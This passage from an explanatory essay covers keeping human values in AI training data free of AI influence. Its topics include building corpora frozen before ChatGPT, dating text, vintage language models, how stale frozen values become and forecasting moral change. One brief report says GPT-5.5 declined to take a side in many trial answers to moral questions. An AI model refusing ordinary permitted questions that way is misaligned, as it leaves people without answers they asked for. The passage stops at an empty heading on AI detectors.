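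Old ratings also cover some values poorly. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six public preference datasets for comparisons relevant to 66 values in Anthropic's written principles. For 17 of these values, they found too few comparisons to train on. A developer who froze these datasets and used them as an anchor would have almost no data for those 17 values.

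In AI feedback, a model scores the answers instead of a human rater. The scoring model's values then enter training directly through the scores, even if the model being trained has read only human text. For example, the post-training of talkie, a vintage language model, used an AI judge. To anchor this step, people could replace the AI judge or, with less work, decide a sample of cases independently and correct the judge where it differs.

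### Written specifications

The most serious objection to anchoring is that human ratings and web text may no longer determine much of what a model values. Laboratories now write down the behaviour they want, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Liu and colleagues treat these documents as the alignment targets and note that companies make the main design decisions largely through internal philosophical discussion.

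*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a research version of such a process. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote training documents based on a constitution, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which its rules applied. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, answered the questions with the constitution in its context. In the final stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded answers that complied with the constitution. No human rater took part in these steps, so human preference data completely free of AI influence would not have changed them.

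It is hard to say how closely the laboratories' own training resembles this. Liu and colleagues list both human and AI feedback among the methods developers use, and Baines and colleagues expect current practice at the leading companies to differ from the publicly known methods. The publications don't establish what share of a commercial model's values comes from human data.

They do suggest that a written document doesn't settle a model's values alone. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on others. If training on one value raised the score for another from a to a′, they recorded the share of the possible improvement:

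G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these side effects (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activity when applying the two values predicted them moderately well (0.45). What a model learns from a word such as "honesty" therefore seems to depend on associations it already has from earlier training data.

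The charter experiment supports the same conclusion. Baines and colleagues trained one model on documents covering all seven rules but gave it worked examples of only five in post-training. The model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained without documents about the charter, so the documents helped but didn't replace examples.

The objection therefore defeats any plan to protect a model's values only by removing AI influence from its ratings. It is weaker against anchoring in general, because someone still has to write the specification and decide what it means in particular cases. An anchor for the specification would be a record of who drafted each rule and whether an AI helped. An anchor for its application would be a set of cases that people decided without seeing a model's verdict.

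### Evaluation sets

Developers use test results to decide which version of a model to keep, so a biased test can affect that choice even though it doesn't change the model's parameters. Models often write these tests as well. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the questions that Tice and colleagues used, including the option that counted as aligned. In the animal study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the training documents and graded the answers. If it misjudged what counts as compassionate, the trained model would learn the mistake from the documents and score well for repeating it.

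An anchor would replace such questions and grades with answers that people gave independently. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. On a scale combining ten values, the leading closed-source models were on average 0.98 away from the human mean, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 between people. A test that models wrote and graded could not have revealed this gap, because it would have contained no human answers.

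## Building a corpus that ends before ChatGPT

Pretraining text is the largest body of data that an anchor could cover, and a frozen corpus is the most direct way to cover it. To build one, a developer chooses a cutoff date, gathers text, works out when people wrote it, removes anything added after the cutoff, and records the result so that any later change can be detected. Most of the difficulty is in dating the text, since old text is plentiful and much of it is free.

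### Choosing the cutoff

The usual cutoff is ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but the web already contained text generated by language models by then. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Robyn Speer's wordfreq, a record of how often people use each word, stops earlier, at the end of 2021. It covers more than 40 languages, according to 404 Media. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since then. Burden and colleagues, however, think that text from 2024 may still be clean enough for training, and that future tools may be able to remove that year's cruder AI writing.

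Builders of *vintage language models*, which train only on text from before a historical cutoff, choose much earlier dates, for reasons that have little to do with AI influence. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, stop at the end of 1930 because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, stop just before the First World War. These cutoffs exclude AI influence hardly any better than 2021 does, and they leave far less text, which reflects much older values. But both projects document in detail what happens when someone tries to end a corpus on a given day.

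### How much old text there is

The main source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web and archives each snapshot. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted the text from all Common Crawl data before 2023 and published it as DCLM-Pool, which holds 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. The pool's cutoff falls a month after ChatGPT's release, so a strictly pre-ChatGPT corpus would have to leave out the pages captured in December 2022.

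For comparison, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of its two models. Meta's earlier models used less, with about 1.8 trillion for Llama 2 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). DCLM-Pool is seven times as large as DeepSeek's training text, but much of it is junk or repetition. Light filtering leaves 24 trillion tokens, including many near-duplicates, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Li and colleagues' strict selection, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion.

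| Corpus | Tokens | Latest text | Size relative to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool, unfiltered | 240 trillion | End of 2022 | 727% |
| DCLM-Pool, lightly filtered | 24 trillion | End of 2022 | 73% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | End of 2022 | 12% |
| talkie's corpus | 260 billion | End of 1930 | 0.8% |
| TypewriterLM's corpus | 54 billion | 1913 | 0.2% |

The percentages are rough because each project splits text into tokens differently. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it answered 64 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent after training with 6.6 times as much computation. Public text from before 2023 was therefore enough to train a small model that was competitive in 2024, though this is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

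Other collections are smaller but easier to date. John Graham-Cumming's catalogue of sources that predate AI text lists a Wikipedia dump from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public code that GitHub made in February 2020. Willison, in *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset*, describes Common Corpus, which has about two trillion openly licensed tokens, 927 billion of them from public-domain books, newspapers and Wikisource texts. The catalogue also includes wordfreq, which contains word counts and no running text. A model can't learn to write from it, but a developer could use it to check whether a corpus is as old as claimed. Speer notes that ChatGPT uses "delve" far more than people ever did, so a supposedly old corpus with too many such words would be worth rechecking.

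Well-known open datasets can include text from after the cutoff. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens that includes web snapshots from early 2023, Reddit posts up to March 2023 and a Wikipedia dump from 20 March 2023. FineWeb, a web corpus, keeps growing. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports more than 18.5 trillion. A developer who wants only the older part has to select it by snapshot.

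AI can also influence a corpus when developers prepare old pages for training. Nemotron-CC, a third web corpus, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion come from a model that rephrased web pages, so a page from 2019 can appear there in a model's words. DCLM-Baseline used a classifier to choose its documents. The classifier's training examples of good text came partly from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of example answers written mostly by GPT-4, so resemblance to GPT-4's answers helped determine which old documents stayed. A developer could train the classifier on human-written examples alone. Asking people to pick the documents may work less well, since Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for this purpose.

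### Why dates fail

The safest date for a text is the day on which an independent archive copied it. Nobody can write a page after an archive has captured it, so

date written ≤ date captured < cutoff

holds for every document in an old snapshot, whatever date the page itself carries.

A page's own date doesn't guarantee that its text predates ChatGPT, because, as Burden and colleagues point out, anyone can easily change date stamps. A site owner can ask a chatbot for an article and date it 2018, or have a chatbot rewrite a real 2018 article and leave the date alone. A developer who downloads both pages today and sorts them by date will classify both as pre-AI. Wikipedia has the same problem even when nobody falsifies a date. The live version of an article begun in 2005 reflects every edit since, whereas the August 2022 dump contains the article as it stood that month. Developers therefore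 need old copies of pages rather than live pages with old dates.

No web archive existed in 1913, so the builders of vintage models have to rely on library catalogues. Luo and colleagues took most of their text from books digitised by Harvard's library and filtered them by the main date in the catalogue. That date is the year of printing for a book, but for a journal or series it can be the year the first volume appeared. Their model, TypewriterLM, had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which they traced to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which has appeared since 1789.

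Some collections have no dates at all. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on Chinese books from before 1840. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule misclassified the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as ancient because his surname is also the name of a sixth-century dynasty. The corpus contained very little from after 1644 except scattered material from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books by title, subject category, length and first 160 characters, and added rules to catch its mistakes. Claude only labeled the books and wrote none of the text in the corpus.

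For a 2022 cutoff, many of these errors are harmless. A book scanned in 2010 may contain an introduction from 2005, which would contaminate a corpus meant to end in 1930 but still predates ChatGPT. Scans that were later retranscribed with a recent AI system are an exception. Levine and colleagues found that such systems make fewer mistakes than older scanning software but sometimes insert modern facts into old books. Developers should therefore check when a scan was transcribed as well as when it was made.

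### Removing later insertions

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They built an anachronism classifier to filter the corpus for misdated documents and later additions such as editors' introductions and footnotes. The classifier checks short sequences of words in each document for signs of a later date.

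The classifier missed some documents. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. In their text, Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, but a caption attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter model. They also report that the larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

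Luo and colleagues had less text and cleaned it in finer detail. They kept only books with high scanning-quality scores and deleted library stamps, web addresses, prices, publishers' addresses and editors' credits. They also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that the model wouldn't inherit a modern vocabulary.

They then asked several vintage models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. An AI judge checked whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't in the question. The conversational version of talkie gave such information for 53.3 per cent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 per cent of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 per cent. TypewriterLM leaked slightly less, but it also recalled much less of what it was supposed to learn, and a model that recalls little will reveal few leaks. Relative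 to what each model recalled from before its cutoff, TypewriterLM leaked more, at about 3 per cent compared with under 2 per cent for talkie. Each model leaked only seven to nine events, too few for either comparison to show which corpus is cleaner.

Liu's audit gives a better idea of how much such tests can miss. Cleaning removed nearly all the modern names and dates that the rules targeted, but this confirmed only that the rules had run, so Liu searched for other signs of modern text. The search found at least four whole books from after 1840, and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The four books make up only 0.05 per cent of the corpus, but Liu has no total for the smaller insertions. The finished model still appeared to have a proper cutoff, and none of Liu's tests of it exposed the late material. Relative to a modern model, accounts of events after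 1840 were about 38 per cent harder for it to predict than accounts of events up to 1820.

Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked events because an attitude to honesty or parental authority usually has no date. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM and that this would be difficult to detect. A developer with a 2022 corpus would face the same difficulty. Asking the model about 2023 news might reveal a leaked newspaper article but not an undated chatbot essay on how to raise children. Archive records of when each page was captured are a better safeguard, and questioning the finished model can only supplement them.

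### What old books cost in quality

Printed text also has to pass through scanning software, which handles old typefaces and complicated layouts poorly. Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of those trained on the human ones. Removing common errors with simple rules raised this to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues are now developing their own transcription system for historical text.

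They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, using the same design and the same amount of computation. On average, talkie did worse on standard tests, but the gap shrank by roughly half when they removed questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have been expected to answer. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

Modern wording in the tests explains part of the remaining gap. Luo and colleagues revised HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that depended on modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite others in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Web pages captured before 2022 avoid the scanning errors and most of the mismatch in style, so we can't use the poor scores of vintage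 models to estimate how much performance a model would lose if its corpus ended in 2021 or 2022.

### How post-training brings modern habits back

Levine and colleagues tried to teach talkie to converse without modern examples. They first took questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias of the period. The model still followed instructions poorly, so they gave it artificial prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

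Talkie's developers acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably gave the model modern behaviour. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in the numbered lists familiar from the web. The developers hope to use vintage models as judges instead, which would keep modern preferences out but require a vintage model good enough to judge.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, based on the wording of the answers. They accepted an answer only if

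words in the answer ⊆ words in the source passage ∪ a short list of function words

with small allowances for word endings and scanning errors. Every answer therefore draws its content words from a document that they had dated to before 1914. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. A version of TypewriterLM trained on these examples then wrote questions for many more answers, which produced 287,860 pairs after filtering.

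The strict rule seems to have reduced usefulness only slightly. On a test of instruction-following, the model trained on the larger set did not differ significantly from talkie on three of four measures. But AI judges still chose which answers and pairs to keep, and selection by a model can pass on a bias even when people wrote the text. Post-training on human-written text is easier with a corpus that ends in 2021 or 2022 than with one that ends in 1913, because the later corpus contains a huge number of forum questions that people asked and answered.

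### How clean text from before 2022 is

The web already contained machine-generated text before ChatGPT, including free machine translations, spam made by filling templates with product names, and output from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The problem varies greatly between languages. When ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.4* added Reddit comments in 2016, it used only English ones, partly because most Italian comments were spam and most Japanese comments came from English speakers learning the language.

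Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the web is model-written, but even one token in a thousand of DCLM-Pool would be 240 billion tokens, nearly as much as talkie's whole corpus.

For an anchor, though, the origin of the text matters more than its volume. A machine translation usually expresses the opinion of whoever wrote the original. Templated spam can distort word counts badly, but it contains few moral judgments for a model to learn. GPT-3 could write opinions, but until January 2022 its default version had no training on human ratings, so it mostly imitated the range of views on the web and lacked the settled outlook that post-training gives a modern assistant. A developer who wants to preserve values therefore has a reason to end the corpus at the end of 2021. Compared with stopping at ChatGPT's release, this gives up less than a year of text and avoids most of what the first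 models trained on ratings wrote.

### Fixing the result

Once the corpus is complete, the developer needs to show that nobody has altered it. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. With the common SHA-256 method, the code has 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. The developer publishes the code and has an independent service timestamp it. Anyone who later receives a copy of the corpus can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

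A matching code proves that the file existed when the code was timestamped and hasn't changed since. It can't show that a person wrote the text, or that the text is older than the timestamp. If a developer hashes a corpus in October 2026 and claims that it ends in 2021, someone could have added to it during the nearly five years in between. Copies that independent archives made at the time can rule this out. People may also ask to have their writing removed, and a single code for the whole corpus would then no longer match. If each document has its own code, the developer can list the removed documents and users can still verify the rest.

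### Who holds clean data

Burden and colleagues think that owning data from before 2022 most benefits companies that run e-mail, messaging, spell-checking and photo-storage services, since these hold vast amounts of old material that was never public. User feedback adds to newcomers' disadvantage, because they can't attract users without a good model and can't improve their model as quickly without users.

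Burden and colleagues look mainly to European Union law for a remedy and find the existing tools weak. Competition authorities can act against exclusive contracts that keep data from rivals, or make access to a dataset a condition of approving a merger, but both cover few cases. The more general option is to claim that a company is abusing a dominant position by refusing access. The claimant has to show that the company dominates the market, is hindering access and has no good justification, such as privacy or copyright. These cases take years, and even a successful claimant may not know whether to expect a copy of the data or only a way to train on it remotely. Germany introduced a special rule for data access in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. The EU's AI Act sets quality requirements for training data, but these apply to AI developers and create no direct duties for the companies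 that hold the data.

They therefore propose new rules for access. Holders of large clean datasets would have to share them with anyone who can show a need, for a payment based on reasonable costs. Large platforms that offer generative AI would have to let competitors offer theirs on the same platform, so that newcomers could collect their own feedback. A *data trustee*, perhaps an international organisation, would store whatever data remains from before 2022 and keep adding text that it can verify as clean. Developers would pay royalties into a global fund each time they trained on the data, with low or no fees for non-commercial research, and part of the money could go to the main contributors.

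The claim that early collectors have a lasting advantage doesn't hold for ordinary web text, because anyone can download DCLM-Pool, and even its lightly filtered version is larger than Llama 3's entire training set. Newcomers still need money for storage and computation, and free access to a page doesn't settle whether they may legally train on it, but they would face these problems even if ChatGPT didn't exist. The urgency of the argument also depends on the risk of model collapse, whose catastrophic forms look unlikely as long as developers keep their old data.

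The claim is much stronger for private archives. No public collection replaces a decade of e-mails and messages, in which people may express their values in ways they don't in public. Compulsory sharing would also have the most difficulty opening up these archives, since the people who wrote the messages never agreed to it. Burden and colleagues themselves warn that a central store would threaten privacy and that someone could hack or deliberately contaminate it.

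User ratings also give the large companies a commercial advantage, but they aren't clean data. People could rate ChatGPT's answers only after its release, so almost all of these ratings date from the period that an anchor is meant to exclude. A trustee that obtained all the companies' ratings would still have very little pre-AI preference data.

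## How value judgments in a frozen corpus go out of date

A corpus that ends in 2021 excludes nearly all AI influence, but people's values have kept changing since then. The resulting value staleness differs from the more familiar problem of outdated facts. Same-sex marriage became legal throughout the United States in June 2015, so a model that describes it as illegal in some states is wrong, and a web search can correct it. A model trained on arguments from the 1990s would also pick up the disapproval that most Americans expressed at the time. Looking up facts cannot correct that disapproval, because it accurately reflects what people thought in the 1990s.

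Search is an imperfect remedy even for outdated facts. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that models with search tools may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. This dependence is even less obvious in a value question such as whether parents may smack a child.

Some attitudes go out of date because the facts behind them changed. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) puts old survey questions to AI models. It excludes one on whether smoking causes lung cancer, because changes in the answers reflect medical research rather than morals.

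### How far opinions move

For a single issue, staleness is the share of people who hold a view now minus the share recorded in the anchor. The American polling company Gallup has asked some questions for decades, so we can calculate how stale a target would be now if a developer had fixed it in an earlier year.

| View | Anchor year | Share then | Share in 2021 | Share in 2024 | Gap in 2024, early anchor | Gap in 2024, 2021 anchor |
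|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 1996 | 27% | 70% | 69% | +42 points | −1 point |
| Abortion should be legal in at least some circumstances | 1975 | 75% | 80% | 85% | +10 points | +5 points |
| In favour of the death penalty for murder | 1966 | 42% | 54% | 53% | +11 points | −1 point |
| In favour of the death penalty for murder | 1994 | 80% | 54% | 53% | −27 points | −1 point |

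Support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of 1.5 points a year between 1996 and 2024. The majority for allowing at least some abortions grew by only 0.2 points a year from 1975, so a target fixed in 1975 would be far less out of date on abortion than one fixed in 1996 would be on same-sex marriage. Opinion on the death penalty moved one way and then back, so the 2024 figure is closer to the 1966 figure than to the 1994 one. A developer therefore can't judge from an anchor's age how out of date it is on a given issue.

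A 2021 anchor was still almost up to date in 2024 on these three questions. Even the five-point gap on abortion is about as large as sampling error alone could produce, although the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion during that period, in June 2022. Three questions from one country can't show that this holds generally, but they suggest that an anchor can stay almost up to date for the first few years after its cutoff.

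### Why a corpus is older than its cutoff

The table treats the anchor as a poll from a single year, whereas a corpus contains writing from many years. If f(y) is the share of its text on an issue that dates from year y, and p(y) is the support for a view in that year, the support recorded in the corpus is roughly

a = Σ f(y) · p(y)

Suppose that a corpus ends in 2021 and that 20 per cent of its text on same-sex marriage dates from 1996, 30 per cent from 2011 and 50 per cent from 2021. Gallup measured 53 per cent support in 2011, so a = 0.2 × 27 + 0.3 × 53 + 0.5 × 70, or about 56 per cent. Support among Americans was at that level in about 2014. The gap in 2024 then has two parts:

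69 − 56 = (69 − 70) + (70 − 56)

The first bracket, −1 point, is the change since the cutoff, and the second, 14 points, is the lag the corpus already had when it was frozen. The shares are invented, and people who write on the web aren't a representative sample. But if real corpora have a similar mixture, most of their staleness comes from old text rather than the freeze, and a corpus with no cutoff would still have much of it.

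Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this lag for factual text in *Dated Data*. They define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well models predicted each version. The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023.

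Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New Common Crawl snapshots contain a lot of old material, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Deduplication programs also miss copies that differ slightly, in one case only in spacing. The text in a snapshot may therefore be many years older than the snapshot's capture date.

The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. Models trained on the Pile, the 2020 dataset, best matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the dataset included and counted three times. A model trained on a version without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. A developer could repeat the documents from 2020 and 2021 in a frozen corpus, which would bring its values closer to the cutoff without adding anything newer. This would also give extra weight to whatever people were arguing about in those two years.

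Further training can also change which year a model answers from. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) assembled about 20,000 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. Its largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 against the correct answers for 2022. After training on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers, it scored 27.9 on other questions. Zhao and colleagues chose training questions the model could sometimes already answer, so the gain came mainly from knowledge it already had. Adding the year and a few examples to the prompt, without the extra training, did almost as well, at 27.4.

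Training the model on answers from 2010 shifted its answers back to that year just as easily. Training it on Natural Questions, an ordinary question-and-answer dataset, shifted them towards 2017, perhaps because much of that dataset reflects information from about then. A developer who chooses old example answers because people wrote them could therefore give a model an outlook older than its pretraining text. These results cover only short factual answers, and attitudes may not shift in the same way.

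### Measurements of language, style and values

Most research on outdated models measures how well they predict words. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text. One model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included some from 2018 and 2019, the years of the test documents. The older model's perplexity was 6 to 16 per cent higher, depending on the collection, and the gap widened as the test documents got newer. Larger models deteriorated in the same way.

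Performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. The older model also predicted terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter" poorly, which suggests that its training text predated a change in attitudes as well as new names and events. But perplexity can't separate the two, because a model may fail to predict an unfamiliar slogan even if its training text already expressed the view behind it.

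*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write from a particular point of view in the past. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One asks what can be affirmed about the fate of the soul after death, and the answer should be one that might have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903. On such writing tasks, the best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7 on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. The test covers knowledge, style and fit with a social perspective, but does not measure values separately.

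As a shortcut for measuring staleness, a developer could ask a current model to answer as someone from the anchor year and compare its answers with opinion today. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate the differences between past and present. The models' characters said "thee" and "thou" where real people of the time wouldn't have, and female characters sometimes became excessively pious. This comparison could therefore overstate how much values have changed.

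When asked to write as of a given year, the conversational version of Talkie, the vintage model trained on text from before 1931, sounded on average about 13 years too modern. Underwood and colleagues think this is because its corpus probably contains more text from the later decades. A firm cutoff doesn't give a model the outlook of any one year, and the years with the most text can dominate.

Yakura and colleagues come closest to measuring values. They turned 12 survey questions into unfinished sentences and had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each one with a judgment and a reason. One sentence was about a wife who takes a job although her husband earns enough for both. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the 12. Talkie's answers typically approved of smacking and disapproved of interracial marriage.

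Ten out of 12 overstates how much moral views usually differ between 1930 and today, because the researchers wanted contested questions and picked some candidates because public opinion on them had moved so far. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers before the researchers restricted its options. To check talkie, they compared its answers to the eight questions that came from Gallup with the oldest available poll on each. Talkie agreed with the majority on five, one more than the four expected from random guessing. The earliest of these polls date from the mid-1930s and some from the 1960s, so opinion may have changed between 1930 and when the polls were taken. But Yakura and colleagues also warn against treating the model as a record of what people believed in 1930.

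The people who published weren't typical of their time. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, of which 37 per cent were parliamentary and legal. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in the corpus by about five to one. They report that the model closely associates "progress" with "dominion", and they chose to preserve such prejudices so that historians could study them. The model differs from a modern one partly because of change over time and partly because so much of its text came from men in public office. A developer who compares a frozen corpus with newer text will also have difficulty separating these two causes whenever the mix of writers has changed.

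### Questions that arose after the cutoff

On some questions, the corpus contains hardly any opinions that could go out of date. The most important of these questions concern AI. Text from before 2022 includes plenty of novels, forecasts and philosophical arguments about thinking machines, but few people had yet used a capable chatbot. A developer therefore can't learn much from the corpus about how teachers feel when half the class hands in chatbot essays, or whether people who confide in a chatbot every evening think companies should be allowed to sell such companions. Even a careful survey from 2021 would have recorded what people expected of these systems rather than what they thought after using them.

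A model trained on such a corpus will usually answer even when asked about something the corpus barely covers. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted their nineteenth-century model about a computer, it described a "hypertrophied lung", which they interpret as an attempt to explain an unknown object using ideas of the time. Text from 2021 covers AI far better than nineteenth-century text covers computers, but a model limited to it might similarly fall back on stories about rogue robots. Its answer would look like an old human judgment even though few people had ever made it.

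Developers could describe the new situation in the prompt and rely on older principles such as honesty and privacy. Experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues give some support for the first step. The older model's perplexity was about 695 when a new word first appeared in a document and fell to 76 at the second appearance, provided the first was still within the model's context. A description can therefore make up for missing vocabulary. But it can't settle the moral question, because two people who both value honesty may disagree about whether a pupil who has a chatbot polish her essay is cheating.

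The alternative is to ask people now, but many of them have formed their views partly through using AI. This makes AI the hardest subject to anchor, and AI companies also have a direct commercial interest in the answers.

### Value lock and the case for an old record

The main objection to static training data is what Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) call *value lock* in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that social movements change what people think and the words they use. A model trained before such a change repeats the older language, and companies may keep using the model because retraining is expensive. Products built on it then reinforce views that many people have abandoned. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more articles about killings of Black people and also revised their coverage of earlier cases. A corpus frozen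 before those revisions would lack the newer account even of events before its cutoff.

The argument applies especially to a deliberately frozen anchor, because updating it would defeat its purpose. The argument's weakest step is the claim that people will adopt the model's outdated views. Yakura and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. They randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 about moral questions. Those who talked with talkie came away with a lower estimate of how much people a century ago valued being good. They were not significantly more likely than the others to say they had reconsidered their own values. But they knew they were talking to a model from 1930, whereas users of an ordinary assistant get no such warning about its training data. The session also lasted only about 22 minutes.

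Defenders of an old record can reply that some changes in apparent opinion are brief or manufactured. Suppose a campaign of fake accounts raises the apparent support for a view by 20 points for one month. In a corpus that covers 20 years (240 months) evenly, average support rises by 20/240, or less than 0.1 points, and in a corpus frozen before the campaign it doesn't change.

However, the first month of a genuine change would have just as little effect. Many genuine changes eventually stand out because they last, but a corpus that never takes in new text can't reflect this. Opinions before 2022 weren't all spontaneous either, since governments and tobacco companies had paid to influence them for decades. The reply is a good reason to update an anchor slowly, but not to freeze it permanently. Using the 2021 Gallup figures three years later would have produced an error of at most five points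 on any of the three issues, while using the 1996 figure for same-sex marriage would have produced an error of 42 points.

### Predicting moral change

A developer could try to predict values instead of freezing or following them. *ProgressGym* is a framework for doing this, built on 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, researchers further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on text from that period to stand in for the people of the time. They used each model's answers to 5,104 questions to summarize its values as 19 numbers, so that any two models can be scored for similarity. The framework sets three tasks, in which each step covers a century.

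In *PG-Follow*, an AI system questions the stand-in for each century and has to match its values as they change:

score = Σ similarity(AI at step n, people at step n)

A system with a frozen target would fall behind after the first step. One that always copies current opinion would do well, but it could still reinforce the errors of its day. *PG-Predict* therefore rewards the system for anticipating later values:

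score = Σ over n, Σ over m, of the highest similarity(AI at step n, people at step k) for any k ≥ m

Matching later values earns a higher score because similarity to the last century can count whatever m is, while similarity to the first century can count only when m is 1.

*PG-Coevolve* adds influence in the other direction. The stand-in for the public also trains on what the AI system writes, much as people in the worked model move towards the AI's position. The score is then higher the closer the simulated public's values come to those that people held later in history.

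A developer probably could not safely use such predictions as an alignment target. Support for the death penalty rose from 42 per cent in 1966 to 80 per cent in 1994. A straight line through those figures predicts 121 per cent support in 2024, when the actual figure was 53 per cent. A curve that levels off below 100 per cent would avoid the impossible figure but would still fail to predict the decline.

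Extrapolation does better on same-sex marriage, but only for some cutoff years. A line through the figures for 1996 and 2011 predicts about 76 per cent for 2024, which is 7 points too high, while a target frozen in 2011 is off by 16 points. A line through 1996 and 2021 predicts 75 per cent, an error of 6 points, while keeping the 2021 figure gives an error of only one point. Extrapolation improves the estimate until the trend stops and then makes it worse, and data from before the cutoff doesn't show when that will happen.

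Another problem is that ProgressGym defines moral progress as improvement, with the abolition of slavery as an example, but its score rewards similarity to whatever people came to believe later. If values got worse in some century, a system that resisted the decline could lose points. The evidence is also limited, because nine centuries allow only eight transitions. The model for each century began as Llama 3, so the thirteenth-century one may still reflect attitudes from the modern web.

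An advantage of a trend measured before 2022 is that AI had little influence on it. In the worked model, using such a trend means estimating d, the change that people make for their own reasons, from the years before AI and assuming that d stays the same. The trend might be more useful as a warning sign than as a target. If opinion on an issue suddenly departed from its earlier trend, developers would have a reason to look for AI influence, although the death penalty figures show that opinion can turn sharply without it.

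## Filtering newer text with AI detectors

A developer who needs opinions from after a corpus's cutoff has to collect newer text and remove what models wrote. On most web pages the only evidence of authorship is the text itself, so the developer runs each page through an AI detector and keeps the pages it classifies as human-written. This avoids value staleness, but the filter lets some AI text through and discards some human text.

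### How detectors work

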